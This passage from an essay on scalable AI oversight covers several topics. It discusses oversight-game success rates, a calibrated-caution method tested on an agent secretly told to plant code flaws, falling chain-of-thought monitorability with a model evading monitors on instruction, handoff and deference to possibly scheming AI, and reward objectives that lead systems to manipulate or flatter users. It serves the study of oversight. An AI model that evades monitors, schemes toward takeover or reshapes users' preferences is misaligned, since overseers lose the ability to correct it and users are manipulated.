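| **Even game** | 9.1% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| **Guard has a 400-point head start** | 50.0% | 57.7% | 52.0% |

In an even game, every extra step makes oversight less likely to succeed, because each Guard is still weaker than the system it oversees. If the rules favour the Guard, two steps are better than one, but four are worse than two because there are more chances to fail. Bootstrapping, in which each generation is only slightly more capable than the last, therefore doesn't help unless the overseer has some other advantage.

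The success rates for the four games already assume the best number of steps. Three of them are close to the 9% that the ordinary Elo formula gives for a 400-point gap, but this is partly a coincidence, because the formula uses a gap in skill at the game and the gap here is in general ability. Debate's rate is far higher only because a judge who guesses at random is right half the time, whereas a random player almost never wins the other games. For even stronger systems, the rates fall further, and Debate's approaches 50%.

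Engels and colleagues calculated these rates from straight lines fitted to single games. They didn't run any chains of overseers, so they couldn't test whether a mistake at one step makes a mistake at the next more likely. The models were also playing roles, and the hidden behaviour in Backdoor Code was often obvious to people. Still, these are bad odds for an approach that safety might depend on.

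### A guarantee that needs feedback

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, take the weakness of the overseers as given and ask how cautious an agent should be. Their method, *Calibrated Collective Oversight*, works like this:

1. A strong agent proposes several actions and scores how useful each one is. One of the actions is a safe default, such as doing nothing.
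2. Several weaker overseers score every action too. An action's penalty is the total difference between their scores for it and their scores for the default.
3. The agent takes the action with the highest value of usefulness minus λ times the penalty. The number λ sets how cautious it is.
4. If the action turns out to be harmful, λ goes up. If not, λ goes down a little.

With a target of 10%, a harmful action raises λ nine times as much as a harmless one lowers it, so the changes balance when one action in ten is harmful. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of harm will not exceed the target, even if an adversary chooses the situations the agent faces.

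In one test, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked on 300 real software problems. About half the time, it had secret instructions to add a security flaw to one of its proposed fixes. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reviewed its work. With a target of 10%, the system accepted a fix with a planted flaw on 9.7% of the problems, compared with 55.0% when it ignored the overseers. In a text-based adventure game with moral choices, the rate of ethical violations was 10.9%, compared with 21.5%.

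The guarantee holds even if overseers can barely tell a harmful action from the default, because λ keeps rising until the agent nearly always chooses the default. Perceptive overseers make the agent more useful, but even here the benefit was small. The agent solved 15.3% of the software problems at the 10% target, compared with 12.0% if it always took the default and 29.0% without oversight.

The method's safety depends on a default known to be harmless and on finding out afterwards whether each action did harm. If people noticed only half of the harmful actions, the method would hold the rate they noticed to 10%, but the true rate could be 20%. This is a serious limitation for overseeing a superintelligence, whose harmful actions people might not recognise. Overman and Bayati also say the method is a poor fit for extremely rare catastrophes. It becomes more careful after something goes wrong,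 which doesn't help if nobody survives the first failure.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Overseers, represented by the Guard in the games, currently have one important advantage. Many AI models reason in writing before they answer, and a person or a weaker model can read this *chain of thought* for signs of misbehaviour. In 2025 several OpenAI researchers, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, co-authored a paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo.

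The advantage has since become smaller. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, which it released on 3 September, reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, defines *monitorability* as the extent to which a model's chain of thought contains incriminating information about its misbehaviour. The system card calls the decrease "substantial", according to the technology news site The Stack. Astra also has more control over what appears in its chain of thought, with OpenAI's score for this rising from 16.1% for Sol to 60.9%, according to the news site Forkast. Astra sometimes succeeded in evading its monitors when OpenAI told it to.

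OpenAI notes that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that it found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text. It also considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. That is encouraging, but if the monitor relied partly on the chain of thought, fewer flags could also mean that Astra's misbehaviour was harder to see. OpenAI says that it takes the trend seriously and that developers need ways to audit alignment that don't depend on the chain of thought.

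Astra uses a looped Transformer, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more computation without writing anything down. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the design so far that nobody can read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

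### From small games to superintelligence

Researchers can score an overseer only when they know the right answer, so they use detective stories, mathematics problems and programs with tests. The gaps in ability between overseer and system are also modest. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the judge alone could solve about 67% of the problems, and the model it supervised could solve about 75%. A superintelligence would be much further ahead of its overseers, often on questions nobody knows the answer to.

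Failures in small games are more informative than successes, because a method that cannot catch a slightly stronger model in a simple game is unlikely to catch a vastly stronger one in real life, while a method that works across a small gap may fail across a larger one. The falling success rates that Engels and colleagues calculated are therefore some evidence for the successor claim, but only for current methods. A different game might have very different odds.

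The plateaus suggest that a large gap in ability would matter much less if developers could turn oversight into tasks with a skill ceiling that the overseer can reach. Anybody who has mastered noughts and crosses can draw against a superintelligence, because there is nothing more to learn. Checking a formal proof is similar, which is why a simple proof checker could end the chain of supervisors who each need supervising. In other tasks, the overseer might reach its limit while the system it oversees keeps improving, and a straight line fitted to today's models would not predict this. Nobody knows which kind of task most real oversight will be.

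A real overseer could also check the same work many times. If each check catches 10% of problems and the checks don't share blind spots, ten checks catch about 65%. The games with a single Guard do not measure the effect of repeated checks, which could matter more than the success rate of any one check.

AI developers have mostly planned for smaller gaps. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's plan. The researchers expect oversight to get harder as the gap widens, so they want AI to help with oversight. They also assume that capabilities will not jump suddenly, which would let researchers test each method on the next few generations of AI systems and fix what breaks. They leave goal drift and new risks from superintelligence to future work.

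Testing methods on each new generation would work better if companies also tracked how well oversight works in their own research. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, define the *oversight gap* as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. They propose that companies record how often AI systems try to subvert the research process, how often people let AI make high-stakes decisions, and how many errors reviewers missed at the time but found later. Unlike the games, these records would come from real work, though they would leave out errors that nobody finds.

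## Would oversight have to be permanent?

Overseers will miss some errors however carefully companies keep records, so it matters how long oversight has to continue. An imperfect method might work for long enough if people need to oversee AI systems only until somebody has safely aligned a superintelligence, but even a very good method might eventually fail if they have to do it forever.

### Reasons never to stop

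Suppose the shopping assistant has ordered a man's food for ten years without a serious mistake, and he wonders whether he can stop checking. That record is little evidence of how it would act in situations it has not met, and even a proof about its program would not cover dangers that nobody has discovered yet.

If the assistant builds a successor, the assistant's good record does not carry over to it. Unless the successor comes with a proof that it is aligned, somebody has to check its aims again.

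If a man gives up meat, his AI assistant's target has to change. People need some way to correct the target for as long as their values might change, which is probably as long as people exist.

This last reason is the strongest, because it would apply even to a perfectly aligned system. The others would be much weaker if builders learned to prove more about successors, or if people stopped building more capable ones. But correcting the target doesn't require checking everything the system does, just as the man can tell the assistant that he is now a vegetarian without inspecting every basket.

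### Reasons to stop eventually

Human judgement does not improve with each generation of AI, so the gap between overseers and the systems they oversee would keep widening. Overseers already did badly against moderately stronger systems in most of the simulated oversight games. People who only review an AI's work may also lose the skills they need to review it. A doctor who has spent years approving AI diagnoses without making any herself may not notice when one is wrong. If the AI is usually right, nobody will discover her loss of skill for a long time.

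Checking also takes time. Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny, in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), point out that for messy conceptual research, checking a project can take people almost as long as doing it. AI systems working at 50 times human speed would do ten years of such research in about ten weeks, and their reviewers might need years to catch up. Meanwhile, a less careful company might build a dangerous system, or terrorists might use AI to make a biological weapon.

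Overseers can be wrong or fall for clever rhetoric, as judges did in the debates about detective stories. A permanent group of overseers would also remain a target for bribery and manipulation. Overseers with the power to correct a misaligned system can also use it to make an aligned one worse.

This could happen without any bad intentions. Suppose the assistant already orders what is good for the man, but an inspector marks it down for buying nuts because they are high in fat. If its makers train it on the inspector's marks, it will stop buying nuts and may learn to order whatever looks healthy to inspectors, so the attempt to control it will have made it worse. The makers could avoid this by watching the assistant without training it on what they see, but then they would need another way to fix real faults.

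These are good reasons to expect oversight to get harder. They do not show that stopping it would be safe, since slow and fallible oversight may still be better than none.

### How small must the risk be?

Let rₙ be the chance that oversight fails disastrously in year n, given that it has not failed before. The chance of getting through N years is

(1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × ... × (1 − r_N)

If the chance of failure is 0.1% every year, the chance of surviving 1,000 years is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. Making oversight ten times safer only makes it last about ten times as long. But if the risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the chance of surviving forever is about 98%, even though the first year is ten times as dangerous as in the first case.

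| Yearly chance of failure | Survival after 100 years | After 1,000 years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.1% every year** | 90.5% | 36.8% | 0% |
| **0.01% every year** | 99.0% | 90.5% | 0% |
| **1%, then 1/2%, 1/3%, 1/4% and so on** | 94.9% | 92.8% | 0% |
| **1%, halving every year** | 98.0% | 98.0% | 98.0% |

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) shows that civilisation has a chance of surviving technological risk for ever only if R, the total of all future risk, is finite. The paper treats risk as a continuous rate, so the chance of surviving for ever is e^(−R). If the risk is 1% in the first year and halves every year after that, R is 1% + 0.5% + 0.25% + ..., which comes to 2%, and the chance of surviving is e^(−0.02), or about 98%. If the risk stays constant at any level above zero, R grows without limit and the chance of surviving for ever is zero.

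In the third row of the table, the risk keeps falling, but failure is still certain eventually because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... grows without limit. This hardly matters in practice, because the chance of survival would take about 10^30 years to fall to one half. A constant risk can also be acceptable if it is small enough and humanity does not need to last forever. *What is existential security?*, which explains the philosopher Toby Ord's ideas on humanity's long-term survival, calculates that a yearly risk of one in 100 trillion would add up to about 1% over a trillion years.

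Nobody expects human oversight to be that reliable. So permanent oversight is safe only if its risk keeps falling fast enough, and it is not obvious why it would. Ord offers some hope about risks in general, because work on understanding dangers and building good institutions also protects later centuries, and people may eventually run out of dangerous new technologies to invent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that richer societies are willing to pay more for safety. Overseers could likewise keep using tools that earlier generations developed, such as better ways of reading a model's internals.

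But if AI systems keep getting more capable while their overseers stay the same, the yearly risk will tend to rise. People could stop building more capable systems, which might hold the risk steady, but a steady risk still leads to disaster eventually unless it is tiny. It would also be very hard to tell whether the risk was falling as planned. If it started at 1% and halved every year, it would be below one in 100 million by the twenty-first year, and twenty years without a disaster would be far too few to confirm that.

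The same arithmetic applies to handoff. Suppose handing off today carries a one-off 10% chance of disaster and no risk afterwards. Oversight with a 0.1% risk each year would be safer for about 105 years and more dangerous after that. Overseeing the systems for 30 years and using that time to cut the risk of handoff to 2% would be better still, with about a 95% chance of success overall. These figures assume that the danger ends at handoff. If AI systems keep building successors afterwards, the yearly risk from that must also fall fast enough.

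### Handing over trust and handing over decisions

People can also hand over some things and keep others. *Types of Handoff to AIs* (Kokotajlo, 2026) distinguishes *trust handoff*, in which AI systems could seriously harm people and people rely on them not to, from *decision handoff*, in which AI systems make the decisions in practice. Kokotajlo mostly means very large handoffs, where the systems could take over the world or are steering society.

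The assistant with the £50 limit is an example of decision handoff with little trust handoff, at least with money, because it chooses all the food but cannot overspend. If the man chose every item himself but gave the assistant free use of his bank account, he would have handed over trust but not decisions.

Keeping a person "in the loop" does not prevent decision handoff. Kokotajlo gives an example from *AI 2027*, a scenario he and his colleagues published in 2025. In it, superintelligent AI systems have orders to obey a human committee. Whenever the members object to a plan, the systems patiently explain why they are wrong, and the members eventually agree. By the time the systems negotiate a treaty with their Chinese counterpart, the members have learned not to object. Kokotajlo compares them to a child king whose vizier runs the kingdom. The king's word is law, but the way to predict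 whether he will invade his neighbour is to study the vizier.

A committee like this could meet indefinitely without overseeing anything. If its members always agree with the AI, they may be right to, or the AI may have become very good at persuading them, and it would be hard to tell which from the minutes.

People might also trust a system but still refuse to let it decide. Kokotajlo imagines a charity's board interviewing a candidate for chief executive who would never lie to them and would leave if they asked. They could still turn her down because she likes bigger risks than they do. Likewise, an AI that would never seize power might have different long-term goals from people's, and things would gradually go wrong if it made all the decisions.

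Kokotajlo expects powerful people to trust AI systems too early but wait too long to let them make decisions, though he isn't confident about this. There would then be an awkward period in which AI systems could take over if they wanted to, while humans still slowed the systems' work on urgent problems by insisting on approving it.

One commenter on Kokotajlo's post finds trust handoff hard to define. A company's employees could destroy it if they all decided to, but people don't usually say that the owners have handed them trust. Likewise, AI systems from many companies that monitor one another could still take over if they all colluded. Kokotajlo describes such a system both as a way to avoid trust handoff and as a mild form of it. The commenter would rather ask how strong the checks are and how much power any one AI has. These questions seem more useful for deciding what permanent oversight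 should preserve, since someone who says "never hand over trust" and someone who calls it inevitable might want the same checks. Kokotajlo agrees that both kinds of handoff are matters of degree, and says he is somewhat dissatisfied with his terms.

### Deferring to systems that people can still correct

Greenblatt and Stastny propose that people eventually stop checking most of the work but keep the authority to change it. In what they call *deference*, AI systems do nearly all the work of building successors, deal with outside dangers and decide on strategy. The systems remain corrigible to a group of people or to an institution that people ultimately run, such as part of the US government. They accept its corrections, follow its orders, tell it the truth and do not manipulate it. They also try to stop anyone else, including the successors they build, from interfering with it.

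An alternative is to build an AI that pursues good outcomes without taking orders from anyone. Greenblatt and Stastny think this is considerably riskier, because corrigible systems would leave people free to change their minds. If the public turned against eating meat, for instance, the institution could tell the systems to change the food supply.

They set demanding conditions for deference. The AI systems must:

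- not be scheming or seeking power for themselves;
- match top human experts in safety research, strategy and judgement, including on questions where nobody finds out quickly whether an answer was right;
- actually use those abilities for what people want when nobody can check the work;
- stay like this through the equivalent of decades of work, and after thinking hard about their own goals.

The systems do not have to be perfect. Greenblatt and Stastny hope for something like the basin of attraction, in which each generation makes the next wiser, more competent and better aligned. They are fairly confident that this is possible but don't know how hard it is to get started.

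They would test the systems on large trial projects, perhaps in fields that people understand better, or on questions that researchers have already answered in unpublished work. If the systems will have five months after handoff and work at 50 times human speed, a one-month trial would cover about four years of human work. People would then only have to assume that good behaviour lasts five times as long as the trial. But judging four years of conceptual research would take people a lot of time, and a scheming system would behave well in any trial it recognised. Greenblatt and Stastny therefore want developers to rule out scheming by other means first, and doing that is a large part of the problem.

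If deference starts well, they guess that the systems have more than a 90% chance of managing the risks given a lead of about a month over outside dangers, though they put a question mark after the figure. Much depends on how much extra work it takes for alignment and wisdom to keep pace with capabilities. That work might be negligible, or it might be ten times the effort of improving the capabilities themselves. If it stayed at ten times, the AI systems would be in much the same position as human overseers, with each generation adding new risk.

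The plan also depends on the systems not manipulating people, because people's authority means little if the systems can talk them into anything. But somebody has to decide what counts as manipulation when an AI is far more persuasive than any human. Greenblatt and Stastny expect the AI systems to work this out, asking people for help where useful. An error in that judgment could go uncorrected, because the people who ought to correct it might already have been persuaded that nothing was wrong.

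### When outside threats cannot wait

The calculation that favoured 30 years of oversight left out the risk from other actors. If a rival's AI project added a 5% chance of disaster every year, waiting 30 years would cut the chance of success from 95% to about 20%. Handing off immediately, with a 90% chance of success, would be far better.

This is the main argument for early handoff. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a plan by Greenblatt and a co-author for a responsible AI company that is between one and twelve months ahead of its competitors. The company stops increasing general capabilities once its models could do all the necessary safety work if they were trustworthy. It uses most of its lead to make them trustworthy, then hands off while some remains.

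Greenblatt and Stastny would hand off to a weaker system, even though a stronger one would be better at the job, because they think weaker systems are less likely to scheme and are easier to test. If people need several months to make handoff safe, it makes little difference whether the AI then works 20 or 500 times as fast as they do. The weaker systems could also take their time deciding whether to build anything smarter. Greenblatt and Stastny worry that companies will instead put off handoff, because it sounds scarier, and keep training more powerful models.

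Greenblatt goes further in a comment on Kokotajlo's post. He thinks handing over trust to AI systems could well be right even when there is a serious chance they are scheming, if the alternatives are worse. In a reply, someone urges him not to make this seem normal, because the fact that people will probably do something doesn't make it reasonable.

Even the plan's supporters recommend it only as the best use of a few months. According to the roadmap, "arguably the most likely outcome of this plan is misaligned AI takeover". The company could instead stop, let itself be overtaken, and give its safety research to whoever is in front, but this is politically unlikely, according to the roadmap. Copying human minds into computers, so that people could think as fast as AI, might take three to five years even with powerful AI and an enormous budget.

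A better reply is that governments can reduce the threat. In *AI 2040*, a scenario that Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, offers as a recommendation and not a prediction, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a verified deal between the two countries, followed by a cautious decade in which people work on alignment and keep the process reversible. Greenblatt and Stastny also say buying time would be much better than deferring in a hurry.

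Another drawback of early handoff is that people may be unable to undo it. A rival's project might fail, or governments might act, but a company that has already handed control to a scheming AI cannot benefit from either. The company would also be the one judging how serious the threat is, and any company in a race can say that its competitors are less careful. So the argument for early handoff works only if the danger is close, people cannot remove it themselves, and the AI systems are more likely to avert it than to cause a disaster of their own. Those conditions might one day hold, but a company that wants to win has a strong incentive to believe that they already do.

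Handoff might not be final. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* suggests that AI systems could hand decisions back, for example if they found they could not make themselves trustworthy at the capability levels they needed, or if they noticed misaligned values spreading among them. It therefore recommends keeping human decision-making institutions in place. The people in those institutions would need to keep practising making decisions, since a committee that had only approved recommendations for twenty years might be unable to govern by itself.

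### Which decisions would stay with people?

The case for permanent oversight is that people should keep the power to approve every successor, shut systems down and change their target, because a mistake about any of these might be impossible to reverse and a good record does not guarantee that the next system will be safe.

Greenblatt and Stastny would let AI systems approve successors, because people would eventually be too slow and know too little to do it well. People would still be able to shut the systems down or modify them, and would decide long-term questions such as how to govern the Earth and what to do with the resources of space. These questions depend on what people want, and most of them can wait. People might also keep the final say on overall strategy, with AI advice, though Greenblatt and Stastny doubt that this would make the systems much easier to trust. (An essay from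 the research organisation Forethought would go further and hand many moral decisions to AI systems that can revise their own moral views.)

The two sides therefore agree that people should control the alignment target and disagree mainly about successors. If no method can align a superintelligent successor, letting AI systems approve one is a mistake, but human approval would not make it safe either, so it would be better not to build one. If some method works, AI systems may eventually be better than people at checking whether a successor has been built properly, and requiring human approval for each one could cause dangerous delays.

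Control over the target has to last much longer, because better engineering will not stop people's values from changing. This requires some checking, but far less than reviewing all of a system's work. The man can stop reading every receipt, but he still has to be able to tell the assistant that he no longer eats ham and find out whether it has stopped buying ham.

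## Which preferences should a system serve when people change?

The man can tell his assistant that he no longer eats ham, but he might say something different next week. The assistant then has to work out whether he has changed his mind or was only tired, and if he has changed his mind, whether the reason matters.

### How steady are people's answers?

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) tested how often people change their answers to a serious moral question. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The patients could differ in eight ways, including how long they had waited, how many children depended on them, how much they used to drink and how many violent crimes they had committed. Participants judged 60 pairs of patients in each of up to five sessions over about two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared twice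 in every session, with the layout shuffled so that people would not recognise them.

Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions. When a pair was repeated, they gave an answer other than their usual one 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair. Someone answering by coin toss would have done so more than a third of the time, so most participants had fairly definite views.

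Participants were less consistent about pairs that they found difficult. Keswani and colleagues take this as a sign that the changes weren't just random noise, but a little noise could produce the same pattern, since it would flip close decisions more often than easy ones. The simple statistical models that they fitted to each person's answers in each session give better evidence of real change. The further apart two sessions were, the less their models agreed, though the correlation was weak (−0.12).

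Keswani and colleagues then trained AI models to predict the answers. When they trained a separate model for each person with a common method, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the 153 least stable participants than for the 147 most stable. For a version of GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers together, the gap was 5 points. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because no model can predict noise. But in three of four tests, a model trained on one session made more errors for the least stable group as time went on, which suggests that the way these participants answered had changed.

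The steadier participants tended to rely on fewer facts about the patients in later sessions. They may have got tired, in which case an AI system should probably ignore the change. Or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case it should follow their later answers. Their choices would look the same either way, so Keswani and colleagues think researchers also need to ask people for their reasons.

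Gallup has asked Americans about marriage between Black and white people since 1958, when 4% approved. By 2021, 94% did, although the wording of the question had changed. An AI system built in 1958 to reflect majority opinion and never updated would now advise people against marriages that nearly everyone accepts. However, Gallup interviews different people each time, so these figures don't show how many individuals changed their minds and how many younger people replaced older ones. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) models change across a whole population, but an assistant that serves only one person also has to cope with changes in that person.

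### Why people change

The man might stop ordering ham for reasons other than learning, reflection or an assistant's paid nudges. He may have a cold and not feel like it, or his new girlfriend's vegetarian friends may tease him.

The assistant should probably stop buying ham if he has learned something or thought it over, and offer it again next week if he has a cold. The case is harder if he wants to fit in with his girlfriend's friends. People get many of their values from those around them, and wanting to fit in isn't sinister, but he may be hiding what he really wants. If an advertiser paid for the nudges, going along with the change rewards the manipulation.

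Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that when new information or reflection changes a person's preferences, an AI system could often aim for what the person would want if they knew more or thought harder. They call this a partial solution, because some changes don't leave a person any better informed. People may take up an art to learn to appreciate it, adopt a new way of life, or just drift. An assistant that looks for the more informed set of preferences will not find one in these cases.

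A single change can also have several causes. An advertiser's pictures of a pig farm might be both accurate and manipulative, and the man might think carefully about them afterwards. An assistant that attributed each change to one cause would often be wrong, even if it knew everything that had happened.

### Changes that people direct themselves

The AI safety researcher Nora Ammann proposes judging a change in values by how it comes about, not by whether the new values are good. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, she argues that people's values are malleable, that only some changes to them are legitimate, and that AI systems are increasingly able to affect those values. She therefore wants AI systems that neither cause illegitimate changes nor hinder legitimate ones.

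One of Ammann's examples is a man who finds jazz boring but suspects that he is missing something. He goes to concerts for several weeks and comes to love it. A woman also comes to love jazz, but because she joined a cult that venerates it and uses drugs and psychological pressure on its members. They end up with the same taste, yet only the woman's change seems wrong. Ammann explains that the man directed the process himself and could have stopped or changed course at any point. Between these two cases she places someone who comes to like jazz because a video app keeps recommending it. Nobody forced them to watch, but they didn't set out to like jazz, and the app may be hard to put down.

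An advantage of this account is that nobody has to decide whether jazz is any good. Religious conversion is a harder case. If someone reads about a religion for a year, argues with its priests and then joins it, the change easily passes Ammann's test. But according to the New Testament, Paul was on his way to Damascus to arrest Christians when he saw a light from heaven and heard the voice of Jesus. He was blind for three days, then spent the rest of his life preaching the faith he had persecuted. He didn't ask for this change and could hardly have stopped it halfway, so it looks illegitimate by the same test.

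A Christian could reply that Paul had just learned the most important fact of his life, while a doctor might suspect a seizure. Whether Paul learned something or was ill depends on whether Jesus really spoke to him, and people who disagree about that will also disagree about whether the change was legitimate. So if we judge a change by the process that caused it, we don't have to ask whether the new values are good, but we sometimes still have to ask whether the new beliefs are true.

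A slow conversion can be difficult to judge too. Suppose a woman joins a strict religious group, freely chooses every step, and comes to believe that doubt is a temptation to resist. She could leave at any time but never will, and it is hard to say whether she has lost the ability to change course or is simply convinced. People also give up that ability on purpose, for instance by taking a monk's vows.

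Ammann accepts that her test would rule out some changes people would have been glad of, but thinks dropping it would risk much worse. She also thinks legitimacy comes in degrees, and that self-determination is only the beginning of an account of it. AI companies can use the test without settling what happened to Paul. They only have to agree that their own systems shouldn't change people's values in ways people can't stop.

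### Deciding for a later self

Sometimes people see a change in themselves coming and try to guard against it. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines a young Russian with socialist ideals who will inherit a large estate and wants to give the land to the peasants. He is afraid that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise not to revoke it, even if he later asks her to, and in middle age he does ask her.

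*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes an AI assistant in much the same position as the wife. Because of her health, Alice tells the assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food.

People usually go by what someone wants now. We don't expect a butcher to turn away a man of fifty because he was a vegetarian at twenty. But it is less clear that his present wishes should take priority if he has dementia and no longer recognizes what mattered to him all his life. In *Remaining True to Ourselves*, Franklin-Hall (2024) asks whether caregivers should consider such people's former values or only their present outlook.

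The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some choices defeat the standard theory of rational choice, which recommends the option with the highest expected utility. To calculate an option's expected utility, a person rates each possible outcome by how much they value it, weights the ratings by probability, and adds them up. *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience* (Randell, 2023) explains why this fails for what Paul calls *transformative experiences*, which teach people what something is like when they could not have known beforehand, and also change what they care about. People deciding whether to have a child can't rate parenthood properly, because they don't know what it will be like. They also don't know whether to use their current ratings or the ones they would have as parents, when they may love the child more than almost anything they cared about before.

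Richard Pettigrew's answer is to treat a person as a group of past, present and future selves. As he explains in Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), the present self makes decisions for the whole group until the next self takes over. It owes something to future selves because they will live with the results, and it may owe something to past selves if they made sacrifices for it. The value of an option is then a weighted sum of how the different selves rate it:

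value = w_past × U_past + w_present × U_present + w_future × U_future

For example, suppose a woman is deciding whether to adopt a child, and only her present and future selves count. At present, she rates staying childless at 6 and adopting at 2. If she stays childless, her ratings won't change. If she adopts, she will come to rate adopting at 9. With equal weights, adopting is worth 5.5 and staying childless is worth 6, so she should not adopt. If her future self gets 60% of the weight, adopting is worth 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 9 = 6.2, so she should. Adopting becomes the better choice once her future self's weight passes about 57%, and Pettigrew says that her obligations to her other selves don't determine the exact weights.

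The ratings may also be wrong. Pettigrew measures them with gambles. If a person would be equally happy with a certain trip to Italy or a gamble with a 75% chance of the best outcome and a 25% chance of the worst, then Italy is worth 7.5 on a scale from 0 (the worst) to 10 (the best). Randell objects that risk is sometimes part of what makes an experience valuable. Climbing a mountain would be a different experience without the danger, and she thinks the risk of becoming jaded is part of what makes it worthwhile to be a teacher who still cares. A person's attitude to gambles may not show how much they value such experiences. Even if each self's ratings were accurate, a 9 from the parent may not represent the same amount of value as a 9 from the woman who had no children.

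Weighing a person's possible selves against each other is also more dangerous when somebody else chooses. The woman is choosing between two lives and has no special power over how satisfied she will be with either. An AI system might be able to bring about many different future selves for a person, including some who are very easy to please. If their satisfaction counts, the system has a reason to create them.

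### Rewards that a system can change

Researchers often describe an AI agent's task as a *Markov decision process*. At each step, the agent takes an action, which leads to a new state and a reward. One fixed reward function sets the reward at every step, and the agent learns to maximise the total.

Carroll and colleagues let the reward function change. They add the person's *cognitive state*, written θ, which includes anything that affects how the person judges what the system does, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ. If the system takes action a in state s, the chance of ending up in state s′ with cognitive state θ′ is

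T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

A system's actions can change both the world and the standards by which a person judges it. Different versions of the person may then disagree about the same action. If no way of behaving is best by the standards of every version the person could become, designers have to decide which versions count.

Suppose an assistant interacts with a man for ten steps. If it leaves his preferences alone, he rates each step at 6, for a total of 60. If it changes them, the first step is worth 0 by both his old and new preferences. Each of the other nine steps is worth 10 by his new preferences, for a total of 90, but only 2 by his old ones, for a total of 18.

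Using a single reward function that treats the person's preferences as one more fact about the world doesn't avoid the choice of which preferences to serve, because somebody still has to write that function. If it scores each step by whatever he prefers at the time, it favours changing him in this case, so it isn't neutral.

### Eight objectives and what goes wrong with them

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that designers could choose. The table applies them to the ten steps, assuming that the man's preferences would stay the same if the system left him alone.

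| Objective | Whose preferences count | Best choice in the example |
|---|---|---|
| **Real-time reward** | Those he has at each step | Change him (90 against 60) |
| **Final reward** | Those he ends up with, applied to every step | Change him (90 against 60) |
| **Initial reward** | Those he starts with, applied to every step | Leave him alone (60 against 18) |
| **Natural shifts reward** | Those he would have had at each step without the system | Leave him alone (60 against 18) |
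| **Constrained real-time reward** | Those he has at each step, but the system must not affect how they develop | Leave him alone (changing him breaks the rule) |
| **Myopic reward** | Those he has now, looking one step ahead | Leave him alone (6 against 0) |
| **Privileged reward** | One set that the designers consider correct | Depends on which set they choose |
| **ParetoUD** | All of them, and none may do worse than without the system | Leave him alone (his old preferences would lose 42) |

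Real-time reward resembles the objective of recommender systems that learn from clicks. Carroll and colleagues imagine Bob, who hates conspiracy theories and rates the first one he sees at −100, but is converted by it and rates every later one at +100. Over three or more steps, the system gets the highest total reward by converting him. They also prove that, in a simple class of cases with one irreversible change, a system that plans far enough ahead will make the change if the person's average rating afterwards would be higher than any average possible without it. In the man's case, three steps are enough, since 0 + 10 + 10 is more than 6 + 6 + 6.

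Final reward has some appeal because people often judge things better in hindsight. But it ignores every earlier version of the person, so a system can do anything to those versions if the last one approves. In Bob's case, even one step is enough to make converting him worthwhile. Carroll and colleagues compare this objective to the usual way of training chatbots, in which people read whole answers and then say which they prefer. Without precautions, a chatbot may learn to win them over by flattering them or hiding information.

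Serving a person's initial preferences seems safer, because the system gains nothing by making someone easier to please. But it prevents people from growing. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it would keep showing him conspiracy theories, and if he recovered, it would convert him back. The system may also still change people. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case of Parfit's in which Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate it if he became one. The best plan by his original preferences is to push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would rate every step of that life at −10.

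Natural shifts reward accounts for how people would have changed anyway. That removes some of the lock-in, but it gives no credit for helping someone become wiser than they would have become on their own. It doesn't help Derek either. Without the assistant, he would never have become a poet, so he would have kept his ambition, and the system would still push him into poetry.

Constrained real-time reward rules out all influence on preferences, including the influence of a good teacher. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the only behaviour it allows is doing nothing.

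A myopic system doesn't look ahead, so it won't take a bad step now to make the person easier to please later. In the example, this protects the man only because the change starts with a bad step. Clickbait gets a good reaction at once, so a myopic system will choose it, while one that planned ahead could learn that clickbait loses people's trust. Carroll and colleagues mention this as one reason YouTube tried training its recommender over longer periods. A system that can't plan is also not much use as an assistant.

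Privileged reward works if the designers pick the right preferences, but how to pick them is the original problem. If they picked the man's new preferences, the system would change him as long as his old life scored below 9 per step under those preferences. Targets based on what people would want after ideal reflection are of this kind. Even the right preferences can lead a person away from themselves, as Derek's did.

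Carroll and colleagues' own proposal is ParetoUD (UD stands for "unambiguous desirability"). The system may influence someone only if every version of that person would consider the result at least as good as what would have happened if the system had done nothing. Among the plans that pass this test, it picks one that it couldn't improve for one version without making it worse for another. This protects every version, but it also gives each a veto. If a drug addict would rather stay addicted, a system with this objective can't help him recover, even if he would be grateful afterwards.

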